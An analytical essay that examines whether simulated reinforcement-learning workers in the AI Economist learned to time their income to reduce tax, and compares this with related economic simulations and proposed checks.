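PPO limits how far one round can change the policy. If *ρ* is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the standard version maximises the average of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*),

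where "clip" keeps *ρ* between the two limits. With *ε* at 0.2, an action that had a 10% chance and turned out well gains nothing more from that round once its chance reaches 12%. This prevents a few lucky years from overturning the whole policy, and it means that a habit such as stocking up has to build over many rounds.

PPO links a house to its tax mainly through the value function. It calculates the advantage from prediction errors, which are the differences between what the value function predicted at one step and what happened at the next. With the settings used here, an error *k* steps after an action is weighted by 0.978ᵏ, which is only 11% for a tax bill 100 steps away. If the value function didn't predict the bill, the tax would count very little against a house built early in the year. But the value function receives information about tax rates and the worker's progress through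 the year. Once it has learned that income in the 50% band leads to a larger bill, its estimate drops as soon as the worker earns that income, so the tax counts against the house almost immediately.

The same must happen across years for the worker to benefit from stocking up. Gathering takes labour now and brings in nothing until the worker builds, perhaps 100 steps later. The value function has to learn that a large pile of wood and stone at the start of a year is worth a lot, and worth more under some tax schedules than others. The recurrent memory probably contributes less over a period this long, because training cuts the recorded steps into sequences of 25 (50 in the 2020 version) and so can't directly train the network to store information for use a full year later. The worker doesn't need to remember the pile itself, since it can see it.

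All the workers share one network, but they behave differently because each has its own observations, including its skill, and its own memory state. Each also receives its own reward. Zheng and colleagues note that when one worker finds a useful behaviour, the others can use it too. The most skilled worker therefore doesn't have to learn tax timing entirely from its own experience. Another worker's training can teach the network that stored materials are valuable, or that rates matter more as the year ends.

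### From no tax to full tax

Zheng and colleagues trained the workers first without taxes and then with them. Most actions require labour and few bring in coins, so an untrained worker that acts at random loses utility and may learn to do nothing. During the first phase, the utility penalty for labour therefore rose gradually to its full level. They say this phase lasted 50 million steps in their text, but 25 million in their table of settings. The second phase, with taxes, lasted a billion steps, the length of a million episodes. The highest rate the planner could set rose from 10% to 100% over the first 27 million steps.

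The workers had already learned to gather, trade and build before taxes began, so they only had to learn when to do these things.

Workers under the trained planner also practised on almost random tax rates, because Zheng and colleagues rewarded that planner for *entropy*, or randomness, early in the second phase. They wanted the workers to experience a wide range of taxes before the planner started to optimise, at around 30 million steps. Random rates are also good practice in timing. A worker that sees rates near the maximum this year can expect them to be about half as high next year, so it does well to store materials now and build later. It could learn this before it faced the planner's settled schedules. The practice can't be essential, however, because the 2020 paper also reports tax gaming under the Saez planner, which sets its rates by formula.

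The shape of the tax schedule can make income shifting hard to learn. As the previous section showed, a worker that averages 100 coins a year under the invented schedule saves no tax from moderate swings in income, and gains only once a good year goes well past 160 coins. PPO improves a policy by small steps towards whatever has worked, and here the first small steps save no tax, so the workers have to find a big swing by chance. Randomness helps them find one. The researchers gave the workers a small entropy bonus, so they kept trying different actions throughout training, and some years turned out far better than others by luck.

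PPO doesn't guarantee that a worker finds the best response to a tax, although Zheng and colleagues call the trained workers rational. According to the 2020 paper, computing an exact equilibrium for this economy isn't feasible. The other workers and the planner were also changing during training, so a pattern that saved tax early on might not have done so later. A trained worker could easily have learned part of the strategy, such as holding back materials when rates are high, without coming close to the lowest possible tax bill.

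## What did the workers do, and does it show learned timing?

The most skilled workers earned far more in some tax years than in others, and they owed less tax than they would have on a steady income. Zheng and colleagues reported this in 2020 for the tax schedules set by the Saez and trained planners, and returned to it in 2022 with many more episodes. They concluded that the workers had learned to time their income. They may well be right, but a worker whose income varied by luck would also have owed less under those schedules, and the published results don't show how much tax luck alone would have saved.

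### One episode in 2020, 400 in 2022

The 2020 evidence is a single episode under the trained planner, after its tax policy had settled. Zheng and colleagues plotted the highest-skilled worker's income in each of the ten tax years, and it varied considerably around its average. The worker's ten tax bills came to less than the smoothed benchmark. They describe the worker as alternating between high and low incomes, and write that the same thing happened under the Saez planner, but show no example. They don't state in the text how large the saving was or how many other episodes looked like this one.

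In the 2022 paper, Zheng and colleagues again plotted one episode, but they added the savings from every episode they analysed in the four-worker Open-Quadrant economy. For each planner, they trained the workers ten times from different random starting points and used the last 40 episodes of each run. This gave 400 episodes per planner, with 4,000 tax years and 16,000 yearly incomes. They saw no tax gaming under the US Federal rates. They again don't say in the text how large the savings were, in coins or as a percentage. They tested differences in social welfare for statistical significance but report no such test for tax gaming.

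Those 400 episodes are also weaker evidence than 400 independent ones would be, because the 40 episodes from each training run come from almost the same neural network. If that network happened to pick up an odd habit, all 40 would show it. That leaves ten independent observations per planner, one from each training run, for judging whether training reliably produces income timing.

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues attributed the gaming to lower top tax rates, an explanation that fits the Saez planner but not the trained one, whose rate rose again above 510 coins. Their own blog post on the project describes the trained schedule as having higher top rates and lower rates for middle incomes.

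The more likely cause is the drop in the tax rate at about 160 coins. The most skilled worker needs to build only about a third as many houses to pass 160 coins as to pass 510, so its income can easily be above 160 in good years and below it in bad ones. The rate above 510 coins will rarely affect it.

### What luck alone would save

When marginal rates fall as income rises, Jensen's inequality implies that even accidental variation in income tends to lower tax below the smoothed benchmark. So a positive saving under the Saez schedule shows only that the worker's income varied, which was almost certain to happen anyway.

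Some of the variation is chance. Wood and stone reappear at random, and the workers' actions are partly random. A worker can have a poor year because others reached the stone first.

Income can also rise and fall over an episode for reasons unrelated to tax. In the 2022 version of Open-Quadrant, Zheng and colleagues start the most skilled worker in the quadrant without wood or stone. It has no coins to buy materials, so it must walk to another quadrant before it can earn anything. Later, as it gets richer, each house adds less to its utility for the same labour. Houses stay on the map until the episode ends and get in the other workers' way. In the final year, a worker has good reason to use up any materials it has left. The worker that gave up building partway through the untaxed 2020 episode is an example of uneven work without tax.

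We can see what this does to the smoothed benchmark with an imaginary builder that ignores tax. It gathers its own materials and receives 22.2 coins per house. It starts slowly, has a few busy years, then slows down, and uses up its stock at the end. Over the ten years it builds 4, 10, 12, 11, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 8 houses, earning 1,820.4 coins, or about 182 a year. The table applies three tax schedules to these ten incomes. The last is the invented schedule from the earlier sections, whose rate drops from 50% to 20% at 160 coins.

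| Schedule | Tax on the actual incomes | Smoothed benchmark | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal | 408.11 | 395.69 | −12.42 |
| Flat 30% | 546.12 | 546.12 | 0 |
| Invented schedule | 691.92 | 724.08 | 32.16 |

This builder did exactly the same thing under the invented schedule and the US Federal one. It beat the benchmark only under the invented schedule, so by that test it would count as gaming only that schedule.

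Larger accidental swings would save more. A worker that earned 101 coins in five of the years and 261 in the other five would save 88.5 coins under the invented schedule, about 12% of its bill. With perfect timing, a worker with the same average income could save at most 252 coins. Accidental swings could therefore produce around a third of the maximum saving. The missing magnitudes matter because a saving would have to be well above that level before it became hard to explain without learned timing. A saving close to the maximum would require several years near 510 coins and the rest near 40, a pattern few people would attribute to chance.

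The US Federal result has the opposite problem, because no worker can owe less than the benchmark there. The amount of extra tax workers owe for uneven income could still help show whether they learned timing. If they had learned to avoid this penalty, their incomes should be steadier under the US Federal planner than in the free market, and they should owe only slightly more than the benchmark. If they owed a lot more, they were earning unevenly even though it cost them money, which would make accidental unevenness a better explanation under the other planners too. Zheng and colleagues discuss neither possibility.

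### When the rates change too

Under the trained planner, a worker can also beat the benchmark because the rates differ from year to year. Write *T*ₚ for the tax function in year *p*, *z*ₚ for the worker's income in that year, and *z̄* for its average income over the ten years. Let *T̄* be the average of the ten tax functions. The worker's total saving then splits into two parts:

Σₚ *T*ₚ(*z̄*) − Σₚ *T*ₚ(*z*ₚ) = [10 × *T̄*(*z̄*) − Σₚ *T̄*(*z*ₚ)] + Σₚ [*T̄*(*z*ₚ) − *T*ₚ(*z*ₚ)].

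The part in the first square brackets is what the worker would have saved if the average schedule had applied every year. It depends on the shape of that schedule and how uneven the incomes were, and it can be positive through luck alone. The final sum is positive if the worker's high incomes came in years when the tax on them was lighter than average. In the earlier example of a flat tax that rises from 20% to 40%, the first part is zero, so the whole saving comes from the final sum.

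The final sum is better evidence of learning. If a worker's income varied by chance, it would be high as often in heavily taxed years as in lightly taxed ones, and the sum would come to about zero over many episodes. One way to test this is to shuffle a worker's ten incomes among the ten years many times and check whether the actual order results in less tax than most of the shuffled ones.

This test also has weaknesses. The planner receives last year's incomes and can set new rates in response, so it could have caused a match between low rates and high incomes. Incomes and rates could also line up because both happen to trend over the episode. And a worker that builds less whenever tax is high would pass the test even if it moved no income to another year.

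The shuffle would be of little use for the Saez planner, because the order of the years doesn't matter when the tax schedule stays the same, and that planner's rates can barely change within an episode. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues calculated the rates from the 30,000 most recent incomes, and a single tax year adds at most 240 new ones across the 60 parallel copies of the simulation.

### Where the incomes fell

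The bracket counts mentioned earlier are the clearest numbers in the 2022 paper that are relevant to timing. Zheng and colleagues found at least 64% more incomes between 204 and 510 coins under the trained planner than under the other planners, and 92% fewer above 510.

These large differences fit with workers aiming for the low-rate band and stopping before the top bracket, but they do not show that any worker alternated between good and bad years. The bracket from 204 to 510 directly affects only the most skilled worker, who accounts for 4,000 of the 16,000 incomes. If nobody else reached it, a 64% increase means that this worker was in the bracket in at most 61% of its years under each of the other planners. The worker could have reached the bracket more often under the trained planner just by working harder every year.

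Timing can either raise or lower the count. A worker that averages 150 coins never reaches the bracket on a steady income, but spends half its years there if it alternates between 40 and 260. A worker that averages 300 coins is in the bracket every year on a steady income, but only half the time if it alternates between 90 and 510, which would lower its tax under the invented schedule. So without knowing the most skilled worker's average income, we can't tell whether timing should raise or lower the number.

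The fall in incomes above 510 coins also has a simple explanation. On average, the trained planner taxed income above 510 at a higher rate than income just below it, so a worker near that point had less reason to build another house that year, whether or not it planned to build the house the next year.

Another result is weak evidence against learned timing. Zheng and colleagues compared the economy after 250 million training samples with the same economy after a billion. Over that period, the trained planner raised its rates on the bands from 39 to 160 coins and kept them low just above 160. This made the drop at 160 steeper and uneven income more profitable, yet the distribution of pre-tax incomes did not shift substantially. If workers were responding to the drop by moving income across it, we would expect some shift. But they may have already learned to do this by 250 million samples.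 The three less skilled workers also supply three-quarters of the incomes, which might hide a change in the fourth worker's.

There is much better evidence that the workers respond to tax rates in general. When Zheng and colleagues trained them under a range of flat taxes, total income fell as the rate rose. And where the rate on the 204 to 510 band was higher, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials, which lowered prices and the gatherers' income. But learning how much to work is easier than learning when to work, because a worker doesn't have to connect materials it gathers in one year with a tax bill at the end of the next.

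### How to tell learning from luck

A few more checks could settle most of this. The table shows the result each should give if the unevenness is accidental, and the result if the workers learned to time their income.

| Check | Accidental unevenness | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how much a worker's income varies between years under each planner | Similar variation under all planners | More variation under the Saez and trained planners than under a flat tax |
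| Apply each tax schedule to the incomes of workers trained without tax | Savings about as large as those of taxed workers | Much smaller savings |
| Change the rates in the middle of an episode | Incomes stay as uneven as before | Incomes become steadier under rising rates |
| Raise all rates for one year only | No catching up in the following year | Materials pile up, and the worker builds more in the following year |

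A flat tax is the natural comparison for the first check because it affects how much work the workers do but gives them almost no reason to prefer uneven income. Zheng and colleagues have already trained workers under flat taxes to estimate the elasticity for the Saez formula. They used only total incomes, but the same runs should also show how much each worker's income varied from year to year. The best flat rate would be one under which the most skilled worker earns about as much as under the Saez planner, because higher incomes tend to vary by more coins.

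Greater variation under falling rates would not quite prove that workers move income between years. Suppose a worker has a lucky year and earns more than 160 coins. The rate drops, so it keeps building. In an unlucky year, it gets stuck in the 50% band and stops building early. The tax has widened the gap between its good and bad years, so its bill will be lower than the smoothed benchmark, even though the worker has only responded to the rate it currently faces. Whether this counts as tax gaming depends partly on the definition. It involves learning, but not the shifting of labour between years that Zheng and colleagues describe.

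The second check is the easiest. Workers under the free-market planner pay no tax, so they have nothing to gain from timing their income. Applying the Saez schedule to their incomes would show how much a worker saves by accident. Any further saving by workers who trained under that schedule would need another explanation. Untaxed workers earn more, but scaling down their incomes until the averages match would roughly correct for this.

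Changing the rates mid-episode is a more direct test, because it varies the incentive while holding everything else fixed. A researcher would stop the training, run two copies of an episode with the same random numbers, and switch one copy to the US Federal rates from the sixth year. The workers receive the current rates in their input, so they could react at once. The best subjects would be workers who learned alongside the trained planner, because they faced almost random rates early in training. Workers from the Saez runs may never have encountered a schedule whose rates rise with every bracket, so if they kept earning unevenly, it might only mean that they had learned a fixed habit.

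The one-year tax rise would help show whether workers move their income or just work less. If every rate went to 90% in the sixth year, almost any trained worker would build fewer houses that year. A worker that times its income would keep gathering materials, save them, and build more than usual in the seventh year, while one that just works less when tax is high would start the seventh year with no more materials than normal.

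Data from human players already exist for a version of the first check. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play a simplified game without trading. The players went through episodes under the four planners in random order, and each tax year lasted 30 seconds. Rates stayed the same throughout an episode, so changing rates would not complicate the check. For the trained planner, the researchers used a schedule they called "Camelback", with high rates between 39 and 160 coins (they divided all the cutoffs by three, because people earned less than the trained workers). They report equality, productivity and social welfare, but not whether each person's income was more uneven under some schedules than others. It would be straightforward to compare the same person's incomes across the four. However, players may have been influenced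 by a screen display that told them how many more houses were worth building that year.

Nobody outside the original team seems to have published any of these checks or independently rerun the tax-gaming result. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, repeats the finding as "intertemporal tax avoidance by high-skill agents" without retesting it. Rawat calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive", but this reservation is about the planner's gains in social welfare, not the tax avoidance.

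A rerun should be feasible. The code is public, and Zheng and colleagues have published a dataset that covers all six layouts and all four planners. Their 2021 preprint also lists the tax-gaming chart among the figures whose data and plotting code are available. The first two checks need only the yearly incomes from the team's existing runs. The other two would require running trained workers again under new rates, but not training them from scratch if the saved networks still work.

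## Have other learning taxpayers found ways to pay less?

Nobody appears to have repeated the AI Economist's result in another simulation. In most later models of households, uneven income can lower a household's tax only if the rates change, and the designers have not checked whether households time their income anyway. The best evidence that a trained taxpayer can learn timing comes from a study of tax evasion, in which a simulated firm learned when to hide its profits.

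### A firm that can hide its profits

Goumagias, Hristu-Varsakelis and Assael (2018), in *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms*, trained a simulated firm under rules modelled on the Greek tax system. The firm makes the same profit every year and owes 24% of whatever it declares. Each year it chooses what share of its profit to hide, in steps of one percentage point.

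The tax authority audits about 5% of firms a year and can go back five years. A firm it catches must pay the missing tax plus a penalty of 24% for each year since the offence, less a 40% discount for prompt payment. If the firm hid a share *h*ᵢ of its profit *i* years ago, the audit costs it

0.24 × Σᵢ *h*ᵢ × (1 + 0.144 × *i*)

of a year's profit, where the sum runs over the years since the last audit, up to five. A firm that hid 27% of its profit in each of the past five years would have to pay about 46% of a year's profit at once.

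The government sometimes offers an amnesty, known in Greece as "closure", which lets the firm pay a fee to exempt past years from audit. The fee is 2.3% of a year's profit for each year exempted. Greece offered closure roughly every four or five years between 1998 and 2006, and the United States had 104 tax amnesties of some form between 1982 and 2011.

When the firm chooses, it knows its tax status, whether an amnesty is on offer, and what share of its profit it hid in each of the last five years. The status records whether the firm is being audited, is using an amnesty or neither, and how long it has been since the last audit or amnesty. These can combine in more than 300 billion ways. A model from 2012 could find the exact best strategy only for a *risk-neutral* firm, one that cares about its average income, not how much its income varies. Such a firm does best by hiding either everything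 or nothing, which leaves few strategies to compare.

A risk-averse firm may prefer something in between. Goumagias and colleagues gave it the utility function

*U*(*z*) = *z*^(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *λ*),

where *z* is the year's income after tax and penalties, and a higher *λ* means more aversion to risk. They concentrated on *λ* = 2.6, because a firm with that value hid 40% of its profit on average when an amnesty had a 20% chance of appearing each year. That matches a published estimate of evasion in Greece. The 40% is therefore not a prediction, but they did not fit the way evasion varied from year to year.

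The firm learned by *deep Q-learning*. A neural network estimates, for each possible action, how much discounted utility the firm can expect if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards the utility the firm just received plus the highest estimate for the following year. A penalty that arrives four years later can therefore gradually lower the estimated value of hiding profit today. The firm trained for 50,000 episodes of 250 years each.

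As a check, Goumagias and colleagues first trained a risk-neutral firm, whose best strategy they already knew. The network found that strategy, which was to hide everything and use every amnesty. Nobody knows the best strategy for the AI Economist's workers, so their behavior can't be checked in the same way.

### When the firm hides more

Without amnesties, the risk-averse firm hid about 27% of its profit in most years, but nearly all of it in the year of an audit covering its last five tax returns.

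This makes sense because the firm is short of money in that year. If it had hidden 27% in each of the previous five years and declared its full profit now, it would keep about 30% of a year's profit, compared with 82% in a normal year. With *λ* at 2.6, a little extra income is worth about 14 times as much to the firm at the lower level. The audit has also settled its old evasion, so it has less to lose if auditors return. Goumagias and colleagues found more generally that the firm hid less when it had more past evasion at risk.

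An expected amnesty gives the firm another reason to time its evasion. Auditors normally have five years to find hidden profit, which at a 5% annual audit rate gives them about a 23% chance. If an amnesty is two years away, they have at most two years, which lowers the chance to about 10%. The amnesty fee also doesn't depend on how much the firm hid, so a firm that plans to pay it has a reason to hide more first.

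The trained firm's choices fit this reasoning. With an amnesty every five years, it hid about 38% of its profit when the next one was three or four years away. It hid about 67% when the next one was less than three years away and its last audit was less than five years ago. The higher figure depends on both conditions, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the amnesty. Both figures come from a small decision tree fitted to the network's choices, which captures the main patterns but not every case.

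Goumagias and colleagues compared the trained firm with one that hides the same share of its profit every year. The last column below shows the difference in utility as an equivalent rise in yearly income.

| Amnesty offered | Average share hidden | Best constant share | Approximate gain from varying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 29% | 21% | 2.1% |
| 20% chance each year | 40% | 31% | 2.3% |
| Every five years | 43% | 37% | 1.2% |
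| Every year | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the amnesty is available every year, the firm hides all its profit and pays 2.3% instead of 24%. In the other cases it gains by varying how much it hides. The gain is no larger with a predictable amnesty than without one, so responding to audits seems to matter at least as much as preparing for amnesties.

These gains are unlikely to come from luck. The firm's utility function is concave (each extra unit of income is worth less than the one before), so by Jensen's inequality a firm that varied its evasion at random would do worse than one that always hid the same share. The smoothed benchmark used for the AI Economist's workers doesn't rule out luck in this way.

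The firm's behaviour still isn't tax gaming, because it is illegal and the firm's real profit never changes. The tax rate is flat, so declaring a lot in one year and little in the next saves nothing by itself. The firm gains because the risk and cost of getting caught change over time. The study shows that a trained taxpayer can learn to respond to a tax calendar, but not that it will move real income between years.

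### Households that choose how much to work and save

Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, built a much larger economy, with up to 10,000 households. Each year a household chooses how many hours to work and what share of its money to save. It pays tax on that year's income, on its wealth and on its spending. The tax on an income *i* is

*T*(*i*) = *i* − (1 − *τ*) × *i*^(1 − *ξ*) / (1 − *ξ*).

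The government chooses *τ*, which sets the general level of the tax, and *ξ*, which sets how quickly marginal rates rise with income. If *ξ* is zero, everyone pays a flat rate of *τ*. If it is positive, a household owes more tax when its income varies from year to year than when it earns the same total evenly. With *τ* at 0.2 and *ξ* at 0.05, values that Mi and colleagues use in an example, a household that earns 100 in each of two years owes about 66.2 in total, and one that earns 50 and then 150 owes about 67.1.

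Uneven work also directly lowers a household's utility in TaxAI, because the utility it loses by working grows with the cube of its hours. A household that works half its usual hours one year and one and a half times its usual hours the next loses 75% more utility over the two years than if it had worked its usual hours in both. In the AI Economist, it would lose the same amount either way.

Households in TaxAI could still save tax by working more in years with low rates, because the government can change *τ* and *ξ* every year. But the list of what households observe doesn't include the current tax rates, although one of the training methods gives them the government's latest action. Households also can't put off tax by storing materials, as the AI Economist's workers can. A household that saves its wages has already paid income tax on them and then owes wealth tax on the savings.

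Mi and colleagues report "tax evasion behavior", but their households have no way to hide income. They compared households trained using MADDPG, a reinforcement learning method, with others that acted at random or followed a conventional economic strategy. The trained households paid the least tax and had the highest utility, but they also worked and spent less, which could explain their lower tax bills without any timing. To tell whether timing played a part, Mi and colleagues would have needed to apply something like the smoothed benchmark to each household's income.

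Timing might matter more for the wealth tax. In one experiment, the richest tenth of households paid about five times as much wealth tax as income tax. A household that spends more this year has less wealth to tax next year, so the rich could cut their wealth tax by changing when they spend, even if their income stayed the same. Mi and colleagues don't test this either.

Two later models keep the same choices for households. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) adds a basic income to TaxAI. Every household receives the same amount, one period after the government decides on it. A household can't increase its payment by changing when it earns, so the basic income adds no new reason to time income. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets several governments compete for capital by changing their tax rates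 on it. A fixed formula moves capital towards lower taxes, so households don't learn this form of tax avoidance. Both papers focus on output and inequality, and neither tests for income timing.

Sharma's method could help with such a test, though. Sharma trained and ran the economy with and without the basic income from the same random seeds, so both versions had the same starting conditions and sources of chance. With 22 pairs of runs, the estimated fall in wealth inequality had a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.052 on the Gini index. When Sharma treated the same runs as unrelated, the interval widened to include zero. Pairing runs of the AI Economist in the same way would compare income swings under flat and falling rates more precisely.

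### Working less when the credit arrives

Two studies from JP Morgan AI Research looked at how households respond to tax credits, which here are government payments funded by income tax. In Dong, Dwarakanath and Vyetrenko (2023), *Analyzing the Impact of Tax Credits on Households in Simulated Economic Systems*, three households choose each quarter how many hours to work, how much to spend, and how much of that spending to cover with credits. The government taxes all of a household's wages at a flat rate, which it can reset every quarter to any of the seven US marginal rates, from 10% to 37%.

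Households can save tax by earning unevenly only if the tax rate changes. At the model's default wage of $32.06 an hour, a household that moves 240 hours of work from a 37% quarter to a 10% quarter saves about $2,080. But households see only the current rate, and the government learned to set its policy only in the final experiment. Dong and colleagues report how households used their credits but not whether they worked more when the rate was low.

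The follow-up, Dwarakanath, Dong and Vyetrenko (2024), *Tax Credits and Household Behavior*, comes closer to showing households timing their income. It uses the same kind of tax, but compares credits paid every quarter with credits paid once a year. The three households differed in patience, valuing a reward one quarter away at 99%, 95% or 90% of its full value. The most patient household worked less in the quarters when annual credits arrived, whereas its hours declined steadily under quarterly credits. These results are averages over 1,000 test episodes.

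The household did not lower its tax rate by doing this. The credits came from the previous year's tax revenue and were shared equally among all households, so it didn't matter which quarter a household had worked in. It may have taken time off because it had more money. It could see the credit in its observations, so it didn't need to plan ahead. Still, the comparison shows that a household trained with PPO, the method used for the AI Economist's workers, can learn to vary its work with a yearly payment.

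Dwarakanath and colleagues report these dips only for the most patient household. The household with the middle level of patience valued a reward a year away at about 81% of its full value, almost exactly as the AI Economist's workers did. The two economies are so different that the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to check how much the workers' timing depends on their patience.

### Changing the AI Economist itself

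The simulation most similar to the original is a modified version in Dizaji (2023), *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Emergence of Social Classes*. It has five workers, a third material (iron) and three types of house. Dizaji mentions that researchers have used the AI Economist to model tax gaming, but doesn't measure tax gaming in the new version.

But Dizaji's version gives workers a new reason to time their income. The planner gives tax revenue to workers whose income in the previous tax year exceeded a partly random limit of 70% to 80% of the average, instead of sharing it equally. If the average is 100 coins, a worker that earns 50 every year never qualifies, but one that alternates between 0 and 100 qualifies every other year. A worker that earns a steady 100 always qualifies and would lose money by alternating between 0 and 200. Workers could therefore gain from uneven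 income even under a flat tax, but only if they usually earn too little to qualify.

The published runs would be weak evidence on this question anyway. Dizaji trained the agents once in each setting, for 5,000 episodes, compared with about a million in the original study. In three of the four runs on one of the two maps, incomes and tax revenue fell to zero before the episode ended.

The table compares the designs. None of these studies measured whether households or workers saved tax by timing their income.

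| Study | Income tax | Taxed every | Choices | When could uneven income pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues; Sharma; Guo and colleagues | Two-part formula, flat or rising rates in the usual case | Model period (a year in TaxAI) | Hours and saving | If rates change between periods |
| Dong and colleagues | Flat | Quarter | Hours, spending and use of credits | If the rate changes between quarters |
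| Dwarakanath and colleagues | Flat | Quarter | Hours and spending | If the rate changes between quarters |
| Dizaji | Brackets, as in the AI Economist | Tax year | Gathering, trading and building | If rates fall as income rises, or to qualify for a share of revenue |

### Searching the law for loopholes

Other researchers have used computer programs to search for legal structures that reduce tax. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of tax and company laws into formal rules. Their program then tried different ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and to license or transfer a patent between them. Its most profitable plans relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law, which pointed to a known scheme called the "Dutch sandwich". The program did not look for ways to time income. Every complete plan earned the same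 revenue from customers in each country, so Fratrič and colleagues could attribute the differences in profit to legal and tax planning rather than to the amount of business the company did.

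## What did the planner do about it, and what could it have done?

The trained planner seems to have tolerated tax gaming. Workers could game its schedule, but welfare was still higher than under the alternatives.

### What gaming costs the planner

Write the coins of four workers, from poorest to richest, as *C*₁ to *C*₄. The definitions of equality and productivity then combine into

equality × productivity = 2*C*₁ + (4/3)*C*₂ + (2/3)*C*₃ + 0 × *C*₄.

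The richest worker's coins add nothing to this score. Each extra coin that worker pays in tax raises the score by one if the program divides it equally. Avoiding 252 coins of tax, as in the earlier example of perfect timing, therefore lowers the score by 252.

So the planner gains by collecting more from the richest worker, but it doesn't necessarily gain by stopping workers from timing their income. Under the invented schedule (20% up to 40 coins, 50% to 160, 20% to 510 and 60% above), a worker that earned 1,810 coins over ten years with perfect timing owed 470 in tax. If it earned the same total at a steady rate under the US Federal schedule, it would owe about 392. The planner would therefore collect about 78 coins more under the invented schedule, even with the worker timing its income to reduce its tax.

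The planner and the workers learned at the same time, so the planner's experience included any gaming the workers did. The planner still made the drop in tax rates at 160 coins steeper as training went on.

The planner could also have reacted within an episode. At the start of each year it receives every worker's stock of wood and stone, so it could raise the tax rate on income between 160 and 510 coins when a builder has a large stock. The builder would see the new rates at once and could wait another year to build. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether either learned to do this.

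### Higher welfare despite gaming

The trained planner beat the Saez planner on every measure of welfare that the researchers used.

| Economy | Gain in equality × productivity | Gain in weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, four workers | 16% | – |
| 2022, Open-Quadrant, four workers | over 12% | over 8% |
| 2022, Open-Quadrant, ten workers | 8.6% | 2% |

The 2020 planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with the free market. In the 2022 experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the trained planner's lead in welfare was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the US Federal planner on a Split-World map.

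In a supplementary chart comparing gaming with tax revenue, gaming tended to rise with revenue under all the tax policies. The trained planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected the most overall.

This doesn't mean that gaming raises revenue. If the most skilled worker earns more, it owes more tax and also has more income to move between years. Similarly, if every tax rate doubles and incomes stay the same, revenue and the saving from uneven income both double.

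In 2020, Zheng and colleagues wrote that the trained planner "remains effective" despite gaming. The welfare results support this, because workers could time their income in every run, so the figures already include any harm from gaming. But the results don't show that the planner reduced gaming, or how much higher welfare would have been without gaming. Workers under the Saez planner gamed too, so its results also include any such harm.

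Zheng and colleagues also trained 100 workers in a simpler economy where each chooses its hours once and pays tax once, so none can time its income. The trained planner and the Saez formula produced nearly the same tax rates and welfare there. The planner's advantage over the formula in the longer game therefore depends on something the simpler economy lacks, which could be timing but could also be trade or competition for materials.

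Direct evidence shows that the choice of planner affected trade. In the 2022 results, the least skilled workers earned 9% more from trading under the trained planner, and the most skilled worker transferred 46% more wealth to the others. In the 2020 results, the builder under the Saez planner gathered more of its own materials and earned less from building. These effects could explain much of the welfare gain even if the trained planner handled gaming no better than the Saez formula did.

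The trials with human players don't settle the question either, because the researchers didn't measure gaming. The fixed "Camelback" schedule roughly matched the Saez schedule on equality times productivity and did better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

### A formula for a single year

The Saez planner invited gaming because its formula takes no account of timing. The formula, given in full earlier, sets a lower marginal rate where the term *a* is larger. This term is

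*a*(*z*) = *z* × *f*(*z*) / (1 − *F*(*z*)).

Here *f*(*z*) is the density of incomes at *z*, and 1 − *F*(*z*) is the share of incomes above *z*. Economists often describe high incomes with a Pareto distribution, for which *a* is the same at every income. If incomes have an upper limit, few people earn more than *z* as *z* approaches that limit, so *a* grows and the rate falls.

The table shows this for a Pareto distribution with *a* = 2, and for the same distribution cut off at 500 coins. The welfare weight *G* is 0.2 and the elasticity *e* is 1 throughout, so the cutoff is the only difference between the two cases.

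| Income | Rate without an upper limit | *a* with a limit of 500 | Rate with a limit of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.6% | 2.08 | 27.7% |
| 250 | 28.6% | 2.67 | 23.1% |
| 400 | 28.6% | 5.56 | 12.6% |

In Saez's model each person earns one income, so a lower rate at the top can only affect how much people work. The simulated workers have ten tax years, and they can move income from a year taxed at 27.7% to one taxed at 12.6%. Saez's formula doesn't include the revenue lost this way.

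It also treats each worker's income in each year as if it belonged to a different person. A skilled worker that earns 40 coins one year and 510 the next counts as one poor person and one rich person. The welfare weights are inversely proportional to income, so the worker's low year gets almost 13 times the weight of its high year, even if the worker has plenty of coins saved.

### The elasticity puzzle

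In 2022 the Saez planner did best with an elasticity of about 3, although the regression estimate was 0.87. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to interactions between workers. The formula leaves out the harm to gatherers when a higher top rate leads the most skilled worker to buy fewer materials. Using a higher elasticity lowers the top rates, which could partly make up for the omission.

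Timing might help explain why an elasticity of 3 worked better than the estimated 0.87. A higher elasticity also narrows the gap between tax rates, which leaves workers less to gain from timing their income. In the example with the 500-coin limit, the rate falls by 16.4 points between incomes of 100 and 400 if the elasticity is 0.87, but by only 6.8 points if it is 3. Zheng and colleagues don't test this explanation. Timing can't explain the 0.87 estimate itself, because that estimate came from the workers' total income under a range of flat taxes, where moving income between years saves almost nothing.

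The method used in 2020 was much more vulnerable. Zheng and colleagues fitted

log *z* = *e* × log(1 − *τ*) + constant

to individual workers' yearly incomes and tax rates. Under falling rates, a high income puts a worker in a low-rate bracket, so the two are correlated even if tax has no effect on what anyone earns.

The regression gives an elasticity of about 1.04 for the imaginary builder from the section on luck, whose true elasticity is zero because it ignored tax. Under the invented schedule, the builder's marginal rate was 50% in its four worst years and 20% in its six best. For a worker that alternated between earning 45 and 500 coins, the estimate would be about 5.1, even if its total income had nothing to do with tax. Economists who estimate elasticities from tax records face a related problem when people shift income between years.

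An elasticity estimate that is too high makes the Saez planner set its rates too low, so the 2020 comparison may have been unfair to the formula. The 2022 comparison avoids this problem because its elasticity didn't come from a regression.

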